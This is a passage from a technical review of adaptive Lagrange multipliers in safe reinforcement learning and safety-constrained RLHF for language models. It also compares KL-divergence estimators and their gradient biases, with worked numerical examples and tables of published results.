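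*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the plain update and adds a separate correction while the policy violates the limit. The correction's strength is proportional to the violation and inversely proportional to the squared size of the cost gradient. Where the cost changes steeply with the model's parameters, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. The correction is zero once the policy is within the limit, so, like Platt and Barr's squared penalty, it doesn't change the solution.

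The correction makes the effective multiplier larger than the λ that the program updates. Suppose λ = 1, the violation is 10, the squared gradient is 4 and the correction's strength setting is 0.5. The correction adds 0.5 × 10/4 = 1.25, so the effective multiplier on the cost is 2.25. A log that records only λ would show less than half of the effective multiplier.

### Multipliers that vary by state

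A single λ applies the same penalty everywhere, whether the robot is next to a hazard or in open space. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, this can make a policy too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. A limit on average cost also permits violations in some states if costs in other states are low enough to offset them. Their method instead sets a limit for each state and trains a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each one.

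A network that outputs a multiplier for each state can make oscillations worse. When training raises the multiplier near a hazard, the network may also raise it for similar states that are safe. As the policy changes, it visits different states, and training on those can erase the high multipliers the network learned for earlier, dangerous ones. Because an ordinary gradient step changes the network's parameters rather than the multipliers directly, each multiplier may also change differently from how the plain rule prescribes.

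ALaM, their method, first calculates what the multiplier for each sampled state should be:

target = max(0, current multiplier + ρ × expected future cost from that state)

ALaM then trains the network to reproduce these targets. For example, with a multiplier of 0.5, an expected cost of 0.3 and ρ = 2, the target is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. ρ is also the strength of a squared penalty, which responds immediately while the multipliers adjust more slowly. ALaM raises ρ by 1% at a time while violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5. In practice, the researchers allowed an expected cost of up to 0.1 by default instead of requiring it to be zero.

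Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with SAC and tested it on eight tasks with five seeds each. The combination had the best overall balance of return and cost among the methods they compared. SAC with PID control oscillated less than SAC with a single plain multiplier, but often had a lower return. When they kept the rest of ALaM but trained the network with ordinary gradient steps, the oscillations increased, which suggests the calculated targets help.

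As a simulated robot's speed increased, the learned multipliers rose in the area around an obstacle, where the robot would need more room to brake. They fell inside the obstacle, because a faster robot leaves it sooner. The convergence proof is of limited use in practice, since it assumes that return and cost have convenient shapes as functions of the policy and that the network can represent the multipliers exactly.

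### A comparison with fixed multipliers

The experiments above compare one automatic rule with another. Spoor and colleagues also measured how well a fixed multiplier could perform, using eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four of them, a Point robot has to circle, reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. In the other four, a Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant has to run as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit.

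For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds per multiplier, for 2,000 runs in total. They used the results to estimate which multiplier would produce a given cost. They then compared that fixed multiplier with the plain update and a PID update at two cost limits per task, again with ten seeds, which added 480 runs. All 2,480 runs used PPO and lasted 35 million steps. The table gives the average cost over the last 5% of training.

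| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Plain update | PID | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 | fixed |
| PointCircle | 25 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 | PID |
| PointGoal | 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 | plain |
| PointGoal | 25 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 | none |
| PointButton | 10 | 11.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | plain |
| PointButton | 25 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 24.9 | PID |
| PointPush | 10 | 11.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 | plain |
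| PointPush | 25 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 20.4 | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | 6.3 | 24.5 | 26.6 | plain |
| Hopper | 400 | 429 | 358 | 347 | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 3.0 | 22.6 | 29.8 | plain |
| Walker2d | 400 | 410 | 382 | 418 | plain |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 16.8 | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 284 | 315 | 387 | fixed |
| Ant | 25 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 18.6 | PID |
| Ant | 400 | 506 | 323 | 377 | plain |

No rule was best in every case. The plain update had the highest return within the limit in seven cases, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. On PointGoal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit on average. The best rule often changed with the limit. On the goal, button and push tasks, the plain update was best at a limit of 10, but PID was best on two of the three at 25.

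The plain update met the limit most reliably. Its average cost was within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, compared with nine for each of the other methods, and never exceeded it by more than 11%. PID's average cost could exceed the limit by much more, as on PointGoal, where it was 27.5 against a limit of 10.

The fixed multipliers often produced costs below the limit. The one chosen for a limit of 25 on PointCircle, for example, produced a cost of only 4.8. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to choosing each multiplier from a smoothed curve of cost against λ, which the runs didn't always follow. So even 250 preliminary runs on a task did not guarantee a multiplier that would produce the intended cost.

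### What a limit costs in return

The runs with fixed multipliers also trace a frontier, the curve of return against cost. Its slope at a given cost limit shows how restrictive that limit is, because tightening the limit reduces return a lot where the curve is steep and only a little where it is flat.

On PointGoal, tightening the cost limit from 25 to 10 cut the plain update's return from 22.8 to 6.6, or about one unit of return for each unit of cost. On Hopper, by contrast, the plain update's return was about 1,683 at both limits, even though its average cost rose from 25 to 358.

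These slopes can vary within a task. The measured frontier for PointCircle is steep below a cost of about 20 and fairly flat above it. PointButton's slope is nearly constant. Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each method at limits on both steep and flat parts of the frontier, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal. A test at a single limit could favour one update rule only because of where that limit lies.

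The frontiers estimate what training achieved, not what the best possible policies could achieve. In theory, the curve of best return should not become steeper as the allowed cost rises, but Hopper's does. Some individual results also fit the curves poorly. On PointCircle, the fixed multiplier had a return of 45.2 at a cost of 4.8, and PID had only 46.1 at a cost of 23.4, although the curve is supposed to be steep over much of that range.

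The frontier also depends on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on PointCircle with five seeds, SAC produced a different curve from PPO, with a worse balance of return and cost. A frontier measured with one algorithm may be a poor guide to choosing limits for another.

### The spread between seeds

The average cost can be within the limit even when many runs exceed it. On PointButton with a limit of 25, the PID runs had an average cost of 24.9 and a standard deviation of 8.4 across seeds. If the costs followed a normal distribution, a developer who trained one model this way would have about a 49% chance of exceeding the limit. The table nevertheless lists PID as the best method for that case.

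The spread can also come from a few very bad runs. For HalfCheetah at a limit of 25, PID had an average cost of 16.8 but a standard deviation of 28.3. Nine runs with a cost of about 8 and one of about 97 would produce these figures. Spoor and colleagues offer the training curves of individual seeds only on request, so readers can't tell from the published averages whether this happened.

Because of this variation, Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. On PointButton, if the spread stayed the same, the average cost would have to be about 11 for 95% of runs to finish below 25. This would sacrifice much of the return, which was about 5.4 for PID at a cost of 25 and 0.5 for the plain update at a cost of 8. Training several models and testing each might preserve more of the return, but it would take more computation.

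The spread also makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. On PointGoal with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier averaged 25.5. That excess is within the uncertainty expected from ten seeds, so its true average could be below the limit. PID's average of 30.8 is too high to explain this way.

### How far the PID result generalises

Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. They describe it as the most common practical configuration, but it provides very little damping because, with equal gains, the proportional term adds only as much as one update of the integral term. Stooke and colleagues used a K_P 100 times as large as K_I in the button-task experiment where proportional control removed the oscillations.

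This setting also raises λ slowly. When the cost is 10 over the limit, the integral term adds 0.001 to λ per update. The plain rule, with its step size of 0.035, would add 0.35, or roughly 0.035 if the software uses Adam for the update. On PointGoal with a limit of 10, even a constant excess of 17.5 would have raised λ only from its initial value of 1 to about 4.1 over a run of about 1,750 batches. The plain rule with Adam could make the same rise in about 90 updates. PID's large violation there may therefore come from its low gains rather than a weakness of PID control itself.

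Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier version of this study as evidence that PID control often fails to beat the plain update. This holds for the setting tested, but the study provides little evidence about PID control with stronger damping. It also compares costs at the end of training, whereas Stooke and colleagues added up violations during training. A rule could prevent many collisions while a robot learns and still produce a final policy no better than the plain update's.

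## Safety multipliers in language-model alignment

To apply a safety multiplier to a language model, developers need a second model that scores harm, because they can't count a chatbot's harmful answers directly, as a simulator counts a robot's collisions. A Peking University team built such a model in 2023 for *Safe RLHF*, which the team describes as the first combination of constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. Later methods still score harm but use the score differently in training.

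### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Ordinary RLHF asks people which of two answers is better overall. That is hard to judge when someone asks how to commit a crime, because a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. The team therefore had crowdworkers first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Their agreement rate was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

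The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which should give harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. In the training formula, an imaginary answer on the boundary between harmful and harmless scores 0. A score of 2 means an 88% chance that people would rank the answer as more harmful than the imaginary one.

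A multiplier needs this zero point because rankings alone determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change how well they fit the rankings, so without a zero point, a limit on the average score would have no clear meaning.

### From every response to the average

The team first wrote the safety requirement as a limit on every response: the cost must be at most 0 for every prompt and every answer the model might give. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with

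average cost + d ≤ 0

where d is a safety margin. It was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the second and third, so the later rounds required an average cost of −3 or less.

The limit applies to the average, as the robots' cost limits do, so individual answers can exceed it. Even the stricter limit permits a model whose answers get cost scores of −8 half the time and 2 the other half. The researchers meant d to control how often the model gives harmful answers, but its control is indirect because that frequency also depends on how widely the scores vary.

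The training objective is

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) × KL divergence

The team split the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost, so after dividing by 1 + λ, its weight does not depend on λ. With their β of 0.1, this weight is 0.05, but the weight on the reward shrinks as λ grows. The effective KL coefficient relative to the reward is therefore 0.05 when λ = 0, 0.1 when λ = 1 and 0.25 when λ = 4. Relative to the reward, a higher λ strengthens both the pull towards the reference model and the penalty for harm, even though the logged β stays at 0.1.

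### The logarithmic update

*Safe RLHF* estimates the average cost with a moving average of the cost model's scores and updates the multiplier by

ln λ becomes ln λ + step size × λ × gap

where the gap is the average cost plus d. This is gradient ascent on λ × gap, using ln λ as the variable. The extra λ comes from the chain rule. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero without a separate floor.

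It also makes small multipliers slow to recover. For small steps, each update changes λ by about step size × λ² × gap, so a λ ten times smaller grows a hundred times more slowly. Equivalently, each update lowers 1/λ by about step size × gap. With a step size of 0.1 and a constant gap of 1, 1/λ falls by about 0.1 per update, so raising λ from 0.1 to 1, which lowers 1/λ from 10 to 1, takes about 90 updates.

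| Starting λ | Updates to reach 1, logarithmic rule | Updates to reach 1, plain rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 990 | 10 |

With the first-round step size of 0.01, the climb from 0.1 would take about 900 updates.

A multiplier becomes this small after a long period of compliance. If the average cost stays 1 below the limit, λ takes about 90 updates to fall from 1 to 0.1, and then as many to climb back. Stooke and colleagues built protection against this delay into their PID rule, but the logarithmic rule lacks it, so a model that becomes unsafe after a long safe period can receive only a small penalty at first.

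Large multipliers have the opposite problem and grow too quickly. Starting from 1, with the same step size and violation, λ reaches about 2.3 after six updates, 9.7 after ten and more than 300 after twelve. Normally the policy would respond and the violation would shrink, but if the violation persists, the penalty soon outweighs the other terms in the objective. These figures assume the update rule as printed. An optimiser such as Adam would change ln λ by a more constant amount per update, which would reduce both problems.

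### Results from three rounds

The team trained Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the team's evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human evaluators also compared the models' answers in pairs. The final model's Elo score, a rating calculated from these comparisons, was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons.

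The multiplier can't explain the whole drop in harmful answers, because much else changed between rounds. From the second round, researchers looked for prompts that made the current model give harmful answers (red-teaming) and added them to the training set. Each round also had new human labels and new reward, cost and reference models. After the first round, the researchers tightened the cost limit from 0 to −3 and quadrupled the multiplier's step size. They also cut the weight on a term that keeps the model close to its supervised training data, from 8 to 2 and then to 1.

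A better test compares the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did.

This is reasonable evidence that adapting λ helped, but the team tried no fixed weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, where a better one might lie. The fixed-weight formula also doesn't divide by 1 + λ. If those runs kept β at 0.1, the KL penalty at a weight of 100 was about 50 times weaker, relative to the combined weight on reward and cost, than in the adaptive run. Some of the poor results at high weights could therefore come from the model drifting too far from the reference model.

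The team published a plot of λ alongside the moving average of cost, which few papers on language models include. The researchers use this plot, which covers the first round, to show that λ shrinks once the model satisfies the limit. They report that in the third round the model was already safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness and improved its helpfulness. A plot of λ for that round would show whether it had become small enough to delay the response to a new violation.

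### A capped multiplier for models that process images

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that answer questions about images. They found training much less stable than with text alone and reported that simple multiplier updates could make the model collapse. They therefore capped λ with what they call a "budget bound".

The paper gives the plain update rule with a ceiling in its main text but repeats the logarithmic rule from *Safe RLHF* in its appendix. The difference matters for reproducing the runs because the two rules behave very differently when λ is small.

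The published curve fits the plain rule better. λ rose quickly to its ceiling and stayed there while the model became safer. λ then oscillated and finally fell to zero, which the logarithmic rule can approach but never reach. While λ was at its ceiling, training used a fixed penalty, so the researchers' choice of ceiling set the trade-off.

Ji and colleagues also tested how much the multiplier's starting value matters. With a fixed multiplier, helpfulness and safety both depended strongly on the value, and extreme values produced gibberish. When they let the multiplier adapt, the final model won about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety from every starting value they tried. This supports the claim that an adaptive multiplier needs less tuning, though the ceiling still has to be suitable.

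On the team's own test, with GPT-4o as judge, the constrained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B had a win rate of 57.9% for safety and 77.0% for helpfulness, where 50% means no change from the original model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on safety alone reached 95.7% for safety. This gap is expected, because a constrained method stops rewarding extra safety once the model meets the limit. Its safety score therefore depends heavily on where developers set that limit.

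### A fixed penalty that acts only on violations

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) reject adaptive multipliers. They argue that primal-dual training guarantees a safe result only when averaged over many versions of the policy, and that nobody can average the versions of a large language model. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues showed the same weakness with their agent that switched between two policies, neither of which met the constraints.

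Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

with λ fixed, at 20 in the main runs. The program calculates the average for each small batch of responses. If the average is within the limit, the penalty disappears and the model trains on reward and the KL penalty alone. If the average exceeds the limit, the full penalty applies.

When a penalty applies only above the limit, its coefficient has to exceed the constraint's optimal Lagrange multiplier, whereas in a fixed weighted sum the coefficient must equal it. The penalty for a violation then outweighs the reward gained from it, and the penalty term gives no reward for going further below the limit. The developer therefore needs an upper estimate of the multiplier rather than its exact value.

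Pandit and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require knowing how much reward rises as the limit is loosened. If λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. The bound is loose in practice. With rewards of up to 10 and λ = 20, it permits an excess of 0.5, which is half the range of their cost score (0 to 1). The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −10, the permitted excess doubles to 1, the full range of the score, so the bound no longer restricts the policy. The bound also applies only to the best policy for the objective, which training may not find.

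The researchers also replaced the cost model, because they found the original rated many harmless answers as harmful. They trained a model for each combination of cost model and penalty, and human evaluators judged the answers. JailbreakBench is a public set of 200 prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe answers, own prompts | Safe answers, JailbreakBench |
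|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adaptive λ | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed, on violation only | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| CS-RLHF | adaptive λ | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed, on violation only | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The fixed penalty helped with both cost models. On the team's own prompts, it added 6 percentage points with the old cost model and 18 with the new one. Evaluators rated 90.3% of the full method's answers to those prompts as both safe and helpful, so the gain didn't come from refusing everything. The first row suggests that the 2.45% harm rate in *Safe RLHF* doesn't hold for harder prompts, although the model tested here may differ from the original.

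The fixed penalty may have performed better because it was stronger, rather than because it was fixed. The new cost score is a probability, so violations are small numbers and an adaptive multiplier grows slowly. Under the logarithmic rule with a starting λ of 1, a step size of 0.04 and a constant violation of 0.1, λ would need about 240 updates to reach 20. If the adaptive runs used settings like these, their penalty was far weaker than that of the fixed runs for much of training.

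A second experiment has the same problem because it compared an adaptive λ that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed λ of 30. Many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe with the adaptive λ, while all answers were in the safe region with the fixed λ but many became less helpful. A fair test would include fixed values between 3 and 10 and an adaptive λ that can reach 30.

The loss of helpfulness at λ = 30 is unexpected, because the penalty should vanish once the average is within the limit. Small batches are one possible reason. The average of a few responses can exceed the limit by chance even when the model's true average does not, and a penalty of 30 then pushes the model further towards caution.

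Pandit and colleagues concede that the right λ depends on the task, and that they chose theirs by testing several values. They suggest developing rules that adapt λ without losing stability, so they object more to current update rules than to adaptation itself. Their training objective also limits only the average cost. They consider a limit on every response too brittle for training, but they propose a version for use after training, which generates ten answers to each prompt and applies the penalty to each one separately before choosing. In a test on 80 prompts, this method selected a safe and helpful answer 73 times, compared with 44 for Safe RLHF.

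### A safety test after training

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, object that Safe RLHF gives no probability that the finished model meets its limit. Their method, HC-RLHF, keeps the adaptive multiplier but tests whether the trained model meets the limit, using prompts set aside before training.

During training, HC-RLHF enforces a deliberately strict limit:

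average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

K depends on the batch size, the number of test prompts and the confidence the developer wants. Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 5, each batch has 64 responses, the test has 4,000 prompts and the developer wants 90% confidence. With the researchers' scaling factors, K is about 0.69, so a limit of 0 requires an average cost of about −3.4 in training.

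The finished model then answers the test prompts. The program calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost and releases the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". In the example, the bound is only 0.1 above the measured average, so a model that reached −3.4 would pass easily. In theory, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of releasing a model that violates the limit.

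The guarantee comes entirely from the test, so it would also hold for a model trained with a fixed penalty or no penalty. The strict limit and the multiplier only make the model more likely to pass. Relying on the test for the guarantee is sensible, because it doesn't matter whether λ oscillated or settled if the finished model passes a fresh test.

In 30 trials of HC-RLHF with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every trained model passed, and none violated the limit on a larger set of held-out data. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in 30 trials would happen only about 4% of the time. However, Chittepu and colleagues don't report the same trials for Safe RLHF, which might also have had no failures at that limit. They did compare the two methods on a three-billion-parameter model at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. The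 researchers acknowledge that this comparison used a single run at each limit.

The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers have good reason to write prompts that don't. It also weakens if developers keep testing new models until one passes. If five unsafe models each have a 10% chance of passing a fresh test, there is up to a 41% chance that at least one passes. "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, but a developer who then keeps the original model may be keeping an unsafe one.

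HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels. This makes the zero point of the score arbitrary, so a 90% guarantee that the average score is below zero does not limit harm to any fixed level. Adding the labels back would fix this without changing the test.

### A multiplier calculated before use

The multiplier λ can also be used without any safety training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method that leaves the language model unchanged. It generates several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward − λ × cost.

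LARA finds λ by a search instead of a feedback loop. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy for a given λ is the reward-tilted policy with reward − λ × cost in place of the reward. The average cost of that policy never increases as λ increases. The program can therefore generate a set of answers once, reweight them for any λ, and repeatedly halve the search interval until the average cost matches the limit. The researchers used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each.

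They ran the search for several limits on Llama-3.2-3B and measured the average cost when the program picked the best of 20 answers.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The selected answers met every achievable limit. The λ required rises steeply as the limits approach the strictest achievable one, growing tenfold between −4.25 and −4.50. A fixed penalty such as the one in CS-RLHF could therefore be strong enough for one limit and far too weak for a slightly stricter one. At −5.00 no λ works, because LARA can only choose among answers that the unchanged model produces. The search shows this before anyone uses the system, whereas an adaptive multiplier with an unreachable target would keep rising during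 training.

The researchers also prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but their error bound is too loose to offer much assurance at realistic sizes. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1, β = 1 and each prompt has 20 answers, one error term in the bound is above 300, although the quantity being bounded can't exceed 2. The measured costs are much better evidence that the search works.

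Chittepu and colleagues concede that Safe RLHF, with its adaptive multiplier, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods they compared, whether specialised reward and cost models or GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. LARA's advantage is that it needs no retraining, so a developer can change the limit by repeating a short search, but the system has to generate many answers to every prompt.

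GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated answers chosen with λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.0 almost the same. The researchers attribute this to the choice of judge, because its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. That is plausible, but the multiplier may also have changed the cost model's scores more than it changed anything a reader would notice.

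The limits in these experiments are specific to each model. The researchers chose −4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because the Llama model already had a low average cost before any intervention. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a published limit of −4 unless they also have the cost model and know the language model's initial average cost.

### Use by frontier developers

All of these experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. None of the five papers cites a frontier developer that trains its products with an adaptive safety multiplier. The closest case they describe is Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, which also had separate scores for helpfulness and safety. According to *Safe RLHF*, people had to adjust the weighting between those scores by hand. A company could use an adaptive multiplier without disclosing it, so the lack of published examples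 doesn't show that no company uses one.

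## What the controller measures

A controller adjusts a coefficient in response to an estimate, which can differ from the quantity the developer cares about. KL divergence is an average over every response a language model could give. There are too many responses to list, so programs estimate the average from a sample. To measure harmfulness, they rely on a second model, which makes mistakes. If the training software has rescaled the reward, the logged coefficient no longer shows how strong the penalty is, even when the measurement is accurate.

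### Three estimators of KL divergence

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three formulas. Each uses a sample from the policy and the ratio r, which is the reference model's probability for that sample divided by the policy's.

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½ × (ln r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r

The average of k1 over many samples is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values vary widely and are negative whenever the reference model gives the sample a higher probability than the policy does. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average differs slightly from the KL divergence. k3 adds r − 1 to k1, which leaves the average unchanged because r averages exactly 1 over the policy's samples. k3 is also never negative, because ln r never exceeds r − 1.

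Schulman tested the formulas on two pairs of normal distributions. The table gives each formula's bias and single-sample standard deviation, both relative to the true divergence.

| Estimator | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

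The noise in k1 matters most when the target is small. PPO's original rule doubles or halves β when the drift in one update differs from the target, such as 0.01 nats, by more than a factor of 1.5. Suppose the true drift between normal distributions like Schulman's were exactly on target. A program that estimated it from 1,000 samples with k1 would still change β after about 36% of updates. With k3, it would almost never do so.

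### Accurate values and wrong gradients

k3 is a good way to measure drift, but training also needs the gradient, which determines how the policy should change to reduce the drift. A change in the policy has two effects on the average. It changes the estimate for each response, and it changes how often the policy gives each response. Deep-learning software calculates gradients by automatic differentiation, which treats the sampled responses as fixed and so misses the second effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that an unbiased estimate can therefore have a badly biased gradient.

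In the earlier yes-or-no example, the policy answers "yes" 90% of the time, the reference model does so half the time, and the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. If the probability of "yes" rises slightly, the divergence grows at a rate of ln 9, or about 2.20.

| Estimator | Average value (correct: 0.37) | Average gradient (correct: 2.20) |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.28 | 2.20 |
| k3 | 0.37 | 4.44 |

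Differentiating k1 gives zero on average because the contributions from "yes" and "no" samples cancel. k2 has the least accurate value but the correct gradient. k3 instead gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results.

The swapped divergence strongly penalises a policy for abandoning responses that the reference model would give, but penalises it less for making a rare response common. According to Tang and Munos, the ideal policy then gives each response a probability of β × its reference probability / (ν − its reward), where ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, the highest-scoring response would get a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.15, and the drift would be 2.39 nats instead of 0.33.

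GRPO normally uses k3 as a term in the loss (the function that training minimises). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that the penalty then "barely regularizes despite a reasonable β" and that nearly every GRPO implementation has this problem.

The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward, as early RLHF systems did. The estimate then becomes part of a response's score, and training changes only how often the policy gives that response. With k1, each "yes" in the example gets a penalty of 0.59 × β and each "no" gets a bonus of 1.61 × β. Training makes "no" more common, which moves the policy back towards the reference model, and the gradient is correct. With k3, each "yes" gets a penalty of 0.14 × β and each "no" gets a larger penalty of 2.39 × β. Training makes "no" even rarer, which moves the policy further from the reference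 model.

A controller can correct only some of these errors. With k3 in the loss, it can raise β until the measured drift reaches the target, although the resulting policy may not be the best one at that drift. With k1 in the loss, raising β only adds noise. With k3 in the reward, a higher β would increase the drift in this example, and the controller would respond by raising β again.

### Experiments with different estimators

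Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on small problems with 100 possible actions. When the only goal was to reduce the KL divergence, differentiating k1 let the policy drift further from its target, while differentiating k3 reduced the divergence more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, the correct gradient brought the policy close to the ideal one, and closer with more samples per step. Differentiating k3 instead moved the policy toward the solution for the swapped divergence.

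The error made little difference when Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. With β = 0.001, k3 and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each level of drift. They suggest this is because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two divergences are nearly equal. But when they trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence between the models, while k3 made little progress.

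*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares k1 and k3 in both positions, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on MATH with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator and position | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero on average | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
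| k3 in the loss | that of the swapped divergence | stable |

Of the two stable methods, k1 in the reward produced better models. With β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6.21% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gains were larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science tests (3.65%).

These results are good evidence against putting k3 in the reward or k1 in the loss, but weaker evidence that the correct gradient itself explains the better scores. Shah and colleagues compared the two stable methods at the same β, which can produce different amounts of drift. Lower values of β also gave better scores with both methods, so a difference in penalty strength could explain part of the gap. Tang and Munos compared the methods at equal drift and found little difference, though with a much smaller β. Shah and colleagues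 also examined the trained models' entropy and swapped divergence, but concluded that neither directly explained the gap.

Large training systems often save time by training on responses from an older version of the policy. None of the four methods has a correct gradient on this delayed data. In tests, however, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still kept training stable in cases where it was unstable without a penalty. A biased penalty can therefore be useful even though it doesn't optimise the intended objective.

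*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, changes the estimator by multiplying k3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that generated it. The gradient of this product includes the effect that ordinary k3 misses, so it is correct for each token.

The correction also avoids very large updates. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001. The gradient of ordinary k3 weights that token by 1 − 500 = −499. If the policy hasn't changed since it generated the token, the corrected weight is ln(0.001/0.5), or about −6.2. DeepSeek's researchers write that the large weights cause noisy updates and unstable training. They also found that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

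Even a correct gradient for each token leaves out an early token's effect on which tokens follow and therefore on how far the rest of the response drifts. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect by penalising each token for its own drift and that of all later tokens. In the paper's main test with a large model, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. The models also drifted less than those trained with a conventional penalty in the loss. In the imitation experiment, Tang and Munos also found that including later tokens reduced the divergence faster.

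### Negative drift

True KL divergence is never negative, but an average of k1 can be. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that this can happen by chance in a small sample. A mismatch between the policy and the way the program samples from it is a more serious cause, because it can keep the estimate negative for an entire run, while chance errors average out over many batches.

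The *Training FAQ* in the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library warns about two sampling settings. Top-k sampling restricts each choice to the k most probable tokens, and a minimum length stops the model from ending its response too early. Both settings exclude some tokens, but the program may still score the others with the policy's original probabilities.

Suppose the reference model gives token A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and all other tokens 0.1 in total. Training shifts these to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in the policy, with the other tokens all growing by the same factor. If the program samples only from the top two tokens, it always picks A or B, and both have become less probable. k1 is ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.18 for A and the same for B. Over a response of 24 such tokens, the measured drift is −4.4 nats, while the true drift of the policy is +2.2 nats.

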